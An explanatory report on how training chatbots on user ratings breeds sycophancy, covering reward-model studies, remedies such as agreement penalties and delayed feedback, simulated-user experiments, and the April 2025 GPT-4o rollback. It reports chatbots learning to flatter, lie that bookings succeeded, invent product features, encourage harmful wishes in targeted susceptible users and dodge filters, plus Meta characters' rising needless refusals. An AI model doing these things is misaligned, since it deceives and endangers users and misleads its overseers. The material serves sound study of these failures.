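Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, either as a suggestion ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or as a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored the replies with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the replies that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average. This share was slightly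 higher when the user challenged the first answer.

This also means the reward models scored truthful replies higher on most prompts. Whether training makes a model more sycophantic overall therefore depends on the training prompts, the size of the score gaps and how confident the model already is.

The researchers then checked whether the gaps predicted behaviour. On prompts where the reward favoured agreement, choosing the highest-reward reply from a larger set made the chosen reply more likely to endorse the mistake. On the other prompts, using a larger set made this less likely. A model trained with PPO also endorsed mistakes more often than the supervised model it was compared with.

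The check on best-of-N is good evidence for the link between reward and behaviour, particularly because the researchers had measured the gaps on replies from a different model. It is weaker evidence about the original cause, because they did not measure the raters' bias. Replies written to instructions may also differ from those a model would write without them.

### A penalty for agreement

One remedy leaves the ratings alone and changes the reward. Shapira and colleagues subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any reply that agrees with a false belief, where

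$$\lambda=\max\Big\{0,\;\frac1\eta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}$$

In the example with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6, the penalty is 0.4, which reduces the reward for agreeing replies to 0.6 and keeps agreement at 30%. In the example with the charming replies and $\eta=1$, the penalty is 0.13, even though agreeing replies have the lower average reward. If the reward already favours correction at the chosen training strength, the penalty is zero.

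Shapira and colleagues prove that this is the smallest effective correction. Of all the models that agree with the false belief no more often than the starting model, it produces the one closest in KL divergence to the model ordinary training would have produced. For example, among replies that correct the user, training favours clear ones over confusing ones as strongly as before.

However, the penalty only prevents an increase, so a model that starts by agreeing with false beliefs 30% of the time will still do so afterwards. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would also take a lot of computation, so the researchers suggest a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. That holds agreement steady on average, but agreement could rise on some subjects while falling on others.

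The harder requirement is a detector that can recognise, during training, when a reply agrees with a false belief in the user's message. The detector could be another language model, a small classifier, or a probe that reads the model's internal activity. Users often imply a belief without stating it ("why do all these so-called experts lie about climate change?"), and a reply can support it just by leaving out the other side. If the detector misses such subtle agreement, training will favour it, because it earns the raters' approval without being penalised.

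Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty in training. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a similar signal when choosing the best of several replies reduced sycophancy. It is less clear what a detector should look for in personal conflicts of the kind Cheng and colleagues studied, because there may be no fact that makes the user wrong.

### Feedback after the consequences

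Another remedy is to ask for the rating later. Someone who is told that cooked rice keeps for two weeks may like the answer at first, but not after the rice makes them ill. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that an immediate rating depends on what the user expects to happen, and that a chatbot can raise it by making the user too optimistic. Their method shows the rater a simulated outcome before asking for the rating. The simulation doesn't use the chatbot's claims to work out what a given decision leads to, so exaggeration can't improve the outcome.

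They tested this on a shopping assistant that could see a table of three products and their features. The customer could not see the table and had to ask whether, say, a television had 8K resolution. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying twice the lowest price scored 0.5.

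A larger language model played the customers and gave the feedback for training. When these customers gave ratings immediately, their simulated satisfaction rose steadily during training while their real benefit fell below zero. In one case, the assistant trained on these ratings claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. An assistant trained on ratings given after the outcome told the customer that none of the options had 8K resolution.

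The researchers then had 200 people each shop with one of two assistants, which differed only in the feedback used to train them. Participants rated their assistant right after deciding and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their needs.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
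| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants were almost tied on the immediate rating, so a company that looked only at that rating could not have told the harmful assistant from the useful one. The benefit of later feedback also carried over slightly to other tasks. On a general test of sycophancy, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the model trained on immediate ratings scored 0.700, and the model trained on later ratings scored 0.667.

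The test suits the method unusually well because the simulator can look up the outcome in a table, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. It would have no such table for predicting whether a user's sister will forgive them. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that problems with many stages and complicated causes would need more elaborate simulations.

A company could instead wait for real outcomes, as Cursor partly does when it records whether users keep the generated code. In ratings of Claude, people who regretted a message they had sent gave low ratings, so later feedback could discourage that kind of help. But people who had adopted a false belief still gave favourable ratings, and waiting longer may not change their minds.

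### Warmth and sycophancy

A chatbot can be warm without being sycophantic. "That's an easy mistake to make, but you should throw that rice away" is friendly and still corrects the user, and even a curt reply such as "Confirmed: two weeks" can be sycophantic. A developer who treats every friendly phrase as a fault would remove warmth that many people want.

To separate the effects of tone and content, Cheng and colleagues ran an experiment in which each approving and disapproving reply came in two styles, one warm and informal and the other neutral and machine-like. Style had no significant effect on how right people felt, how willing they were to make amends, or how they rated the reply's quality, whereas approval changed all three. This suggests that the harm came from the content of the replies, and that giving a sycophantic chatbot a more neutral tone would not fix it. The experiment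 tested only single replies, though, and Meta's results with heart emojis suggest that a cheerful tone does attract reactions in a real product.

Users disagree about how much validation they want. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects users' accounts of ChatGPT. Some complained that it never pushed back, and one described people who drift away from their friends because ChatGPT keeps telling them they are on the right path. Others valued the validation as emotional support, and some compared it to established psychotherapy methods.

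Users may give a thumbs-up to comfort that helps them through a bad night, or to encouragement to cut off a friend who was right, and the rating doesn't show which. The penalty for agreement could in principle leave comforting replies unpenalised, since it applies only to replies that endorse a false belief. In practice this depends on the detector, which might mistake "I understand why you're angry" for an endorsement like "you were right to shout at him".

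### The case for users over annotators

Paid annotators have biases too, and user ratings can correct some of them. As Han and colleagues argue, written guidelines can miss what users want. An annotator told to reward thorough answers may prefer four paragraphs about rice when the user wanted a number. Users also know things that annotators have to guess, such as whether the code ran or whether a joke suited the friend it was for.

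In Meta's experiments, Han and colleagues found that predicted hearts generally rose and fell with annotators' judgements of helpfulness, but tended to move in the opposite direction to safety.

Annotators' data may favour disempowering replies less than users' ratings do. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over a user's judgement or actions, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model choose among them. Letting it choose from more replies barely changed the share of disempowering ones it picked. The preference model therefore didn't favour disempowering replies as users' thumbs ratings did, but it didn't select against them either. The prompts were artificial, and the language model that classified the replies sometimes gave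 different labels to replies with no apparent difference.

Users' ratings are most useful where the user is the best judge, as with length, tone and whether the reply answered the question, and least useful where the user has a stake in being right, as in a quarrel. An annotator has no stake in a stranger's quarrel, but still reads only the user's account of it.

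## What happens when the process is repeated

A released model helps produce the data for its successor, so a small preference among users can affect several versions in a row. The model shapes its conversations with users, because its replies become part of them and users adapt to what it does. People who like the model stay and rate it, while others leave. Their ratings help train the next version. Ratings and usage in an A/B test then help the developer decide whether to launch that version.

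Ratings can change from one version to the next even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose half of a chatbot's 1,000 users like it to agree with them and half like it to correct them. With each release, 5% of the first group and 15% of the second leave. After four releases, about 407 of the first group and 261 of the second remain, so people who like agreement make up 61% of the users. A reward model trained on their ratings would learn a preference that the original users, taken together, didn't have.

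### Agreement over several versions

In the earlier example, a model agreed with a user's false belief 30% of the time, and one round of training on slightly biased ratings raised this to 39%. Suppose the developer uses each new version as the reference model for the next round, and agreeing replies still receive 0.4 more reward than correcting ones. Agreement rises to 49%, then 59%, then 68% over the next three rounds.

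Each round multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.49. If $p_0$ is the original rate and $p_n$ is the rate after $n$ rounds, then

$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{0.4n}$$

Four light rounds have the same effect as one round with a quarter of the KL penalty. The model keeps drifting despite the penalty because each round measures distance from the latest version, which has already moved away from the original. If every round started from the original model and kept it as the reference, agreement would stay at 39%.

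The example assumes that raters always prefer agreement by the same margin, about 60% to 40%, but that margin could shrink or grow. If users grow tired of flattery and the gap in reward halves every round, agreement never rises above 49%. If users who want corrections leave, the gap could widen.

It also assumes that each version is trained from the last one. This is roughly true of Cursor's live training, which keeps updating the same model. But OpenAI describes its ChatGPT updates as new post-training of a pre-trained base model, and *CharacterFlywheel* describes a training process that begins with the original Llama 3.1 70B. Starting over discards the previous version's parameters, so earlier versions can influence the new one only through the data, the reward models and the decisions about what to launch.

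Training data alone can pass a good deal of the drift from one version to the next. Suppose every version starts from the base model, but the previous version wrote half of the replies it first learns to imitate. If imitation reproduces the mixture exactly, the second version starts reinforcement learning at 34.5% agreement, halfway between 30% and 39%, and ends at 44%. The next two versions reach 47% and 48%. The drift is smaller than before and levels off just below 50%, but that is still well above the 39% that a single round produces.

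Launch decisions can add to this even when the reward includes no ratings. Suppose a developer trains five candidates whose rates of agreement vary by chance around 39%, with a standard deviation of three points. If users prefer the most agreeable candidate, launching their favourite raises the expected rate to about 42.5%. The developer will probably train the next candidates with a variation of the launched model's recipe.

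### Experiments with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of the whole loop in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They began with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to users played by a language model, which also gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The researchers then trained the chatbot on those ratings with KTO, the method for single ratings described earlier, and used the updated version in the next round. They repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

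| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish and even give advice on carrying it out |
| Booking a ticket with a broken tool | Not hearing about the error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as smoking | Conversations after they had taken the step and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks |
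| Political questions | Agreement with their views | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. KTO only learns from replies that the model already gives, and the starting model's replies were mostly harmless, so small differences between harmless replies must have been enough to start moving the model towards harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

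In those tests every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unlikely in real life. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy test with a population in which only 2% did so and the rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot still learned to encourage harmful wishes, but only with the 2%, whom it identified from background details in the conversation. In most runs these details suggested that the user was gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the targeting also occurred without such hints.

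A small group can have this effect because a model can give different replies to different people. Suppose the 2% of users who are susceptible approve of encouragement 90% of the time and of sound advice 30% of the time, while for everyone else the figures are 10% and 60%. Giving everyone sound advice gets 59.4% approval, and encouraging everyone gets 11.6%. Encouraging only the susceptible users and giving the rest sound advice gets 60.6%. Ratings from the other 98% don't discourage this, because their conversations look different. Paid annotators are harder to target, since the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply.

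Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity mostly did not detect the problem. The models trained on bad ratings often scored about the same as the original model, and when 2% of users were susceptible, their scores did not differ.

Two remedies had mixed results. Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data. This hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy test, but it improved the benchmark scores, so a developer could have concluded that the model was safer. They then had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before each round. This often helped, but in the booking test the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and learned to discourage people from travelling, for instance by mentioning bad weather at their destination. In the therapy and political tests, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations,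 and the chatbot learned from borderline ones that remained.

These experiments show what repeated training can produce if some users rate this way, but not how many real users do, because the researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward harm. The researchers also concede that the advice setting was unrealistic. Ratings were the chatbot's main source of training, whereas commercial developers usually combine them with other rewards.

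Later work found that the loop can fail even without a preference for flattery. Some of Kongsilp's simulations of a small shopping assistant, described earlier, ran for up to a year. When the true outcome of each purchase determined which attempts the model trained on, its test score rose from about 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed near that level in the year-long run. When the model judged its own attempts with the help of users' comments, the average score of five year-long runs peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to its starting level of 15 about a week later, and was 5 after a year.

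Kongsilp also tried a separate model that only read users' reactions. One version mistook polite exits for praise, such as when users thanked the assistant for trying. Three of its five runs collapsed after the first night, when they had trained on one to three failed conversations that ended this way. In those runs, the assistant then hardly ever completed a purchase, so nearly all the conversations it could learn from were failures.

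An improved reader first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs scored 53 to 60 on day 14, close to the 63 achieved by training on true outcomes. By day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though at most 10% of the attempts they trained on were failures. The cause is unknown. A shortage of examples may have contributed, since the reader accepted only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 when training used true outcomes. But in another experiment, runs with even fewer examples kept their gains for two weeks.

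Even correct examples can make a model worse at some tasks if too many of them come from one kind of task. In a customer-service test, a 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained only on real successes, about three quarters of them from airline tasks. Its success rate rose from 28% to 35% on airline tasks but fell from 32% to 10% on telecom tasks, which were not included in the training.

A chatbot with millions of users is much less likely to collapse because of three mistaken ratings, and Kongsilp's models were tiny by current standards. More generally, a short test can miss a later decline, as a two-week trial of the improved reader would have.

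### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case in a real product is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how OpenAI chose the update. Engineers made many candidates and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the replies of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily, a measure that had become important to the company.

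The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and the additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model did well in OpenAI's offline tests, but some of the company's expert testers thought it felt slightly off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to validate users and prolong conversations. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, and it relied on the favourable numbers rather than the testers' impressions.

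OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained about absurd flattery. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

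The complaints don't prove that the A/B test was wrong about what most users liked. People who complain in public may not be typical users, and praise that is pleasant in one reply may become irritating after a weekend of use. OpenAI's account gives no figures from the test that could help settle this.

The restored version had a similar problem. It came from late March, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. When a problem has built up over several updates, going back one version undoes only the latest change, and going back further may also remove improvements made in those updates.

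OpenAI did not claim that the thumbs data alone caused the sycophancy or estimate its share, and it reported no experiment that removed only that signal. It wrote that the changes had each looked beneficial on their own but might have caused sycophancy in combination. It believed they had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable replies and had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

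Adding a new signal can change which replies earn the higher total reward. Suppose correcting replies score 0.2 higher than agreeing ones on the main reward but 0.8 lower on user ratings. If ratings make up 10% of the total weight, correcting replies still score 0.1 higher overall. If they make up 30%, agreeing replies score 0.1 higher, although neither signal has changed.

Other accounts put more of the blame on user feedback. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams at the company found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Their account fits OpenAI's later explanation, but gives only one of the several causes that OpenAI says worked together.

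OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to expert testers, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even small updates together with their known limitations. In its first statement, it promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. These changes would weaken the link between ratings and launches if OpenAI carries them out, but they wouldn't remove ratings from training.

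### After the rollback

Measured sycophancy did fall from GPT-4o to GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward when training GPT-5, which it released that August. This resembles the penalty for agreement that Shapira and colleagues proposed. On a fixed set of messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, GPT-5's main chat model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, the chat model's replies were sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o's for free users and 75% less often for paying users.

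The drop in real conversations is the stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on a fixed set of messages. But OpenAI published only the relative change, so the remaining rate is unknown. If similar graders produced the training reward and the test scores, both could have missed the same subtle flattery. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought that GPT-5 had improved but that its sycophancy "still isn't great".

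OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that, for an update that October, the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced unsatisfactory replies in conversations with people in distress by 65–80%. For later models, including GPT-5.5, OpenAI has estimated how often they produce disallowed content in conversations that resemble real traffic. Such a test is more likely than a general benchmark to include the kinds of conversation in which a model has learned to misbehave, but if 2% of users are susceptible, it would need a large sample.

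Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with people, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Two months later Altman asked employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that these signals include one-click feedback, and that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of relying on this feedback and could now benefit from the higher engagement.

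The blogger ziyunli quotes a passage from the same article in which people involved in the training describe "local user preference optimization", which trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of replies that ChatGPT offered millions of times a day. If their account is right, thumbs ratings were only one of the user signals behind GPT-4o. Early versions that relied heavily on such signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning, so the gain in popularity didn't come from better answers to hard questions.

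OpenAI also uses users' reactions to decide which model answers a message. GPT-5 launched with a router that chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. OpenAI trains the router on when users switch models, which replies they prefer and how often answers are correct. The router could therefore learn from ratings to send people to a more pleasing model, even if no chat model was trained on those ratings.

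The Decoder, relaying a report by The Information, describes signs that engagement measures are taking precedence in OpenAI's post-training. This account is second-hand and, like the accounts of Altman's memo, doesn't include the weight given to ratings in any current model. OpenAI's documents confirm that it has trained against sycophancy, but the reporting suggests that the pressure to use approval in training has grown again.

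The people who keep using an old model can differ from everyone else, as the retirement of GPT-4o in February 2026 shows. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day, and that many of its admirers protested, partly because they found the newer model's personality cold. That group would probably have rated GPT-4o very favourably, but OpenAI would have learned little from those ratings about the people who had moved on.

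### Style over 15 versions of Meta's characters

Meta's character chatbots are a partial counter-example, since their developers noticed some drifts and reversed them. The best-documented case is the rise and fall in emoji use around version 12, described earlier. Needless refusals also rose and then fell, peaking above 30% on internal test prompts in versions 5 and 6 and settling around 20% by version 15.

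*CharacterFlywheel* calls this process self-correcting, but the corrections came from people who could measure each fault and agreed that it was a fault. The corrections were also incomplete, as the share of replies with emojis was still more than three times as high in version 15 as in version 1. That may have been a sensible level for a social chatbot, or the drift may have ended there once nobody found it excessive.

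In Meta's earlier emoji experiment, emojis spread although the reward model couldn't detect them. The model probably copied the style of the conversations it was continuing, which contain the previous version's replies. A new version can therefore pick up habits such as emoji use from its predecessor, even if it starts from a Llama model that wasn't trained on any Meta character's replies.

Stock phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown" spread in a similar way. Meta's developers wrote a program that removes overused phrases and broken formatting from both the fine-tuning data and the conversations used in reinforcement learning. Repetitive phrases in live conversations fell by 60%. A filter like this works only on habits that developers have already identified and can describe in a rule.

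The share of replies that a language model classified as positive in tone kept rising, from about 45% for version 1 to about 60% for version 15. Part of the rise may have come from fixing other faults, since the share of preachy replies fell from about 25% to under 18% and the characters became more willing to cooperate. The developers considered the more uplifting tone an improvement, so they had no reason to reverse it.

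The increase averages about one percentage point per version. In the simplified model used above for agreement, a preference of 51% to 49% in every round would be enough to produce it. A test of 1,000 replies has a margin of error of about three points, so a developer who compares each version only with the one before could miss every increase. Comparing each version with the first would reveal the full 15-point increase.

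The characters in *CharacterFlywheel* became more cheerful, but it is unclear whether they also became more sycophantic. A more positive tone is not necessarily more sycophantic, and the paper's main measures cover length, formatting, refusals, preachiness and obedience to a character's instructions, but not how often a character agrees with something false.
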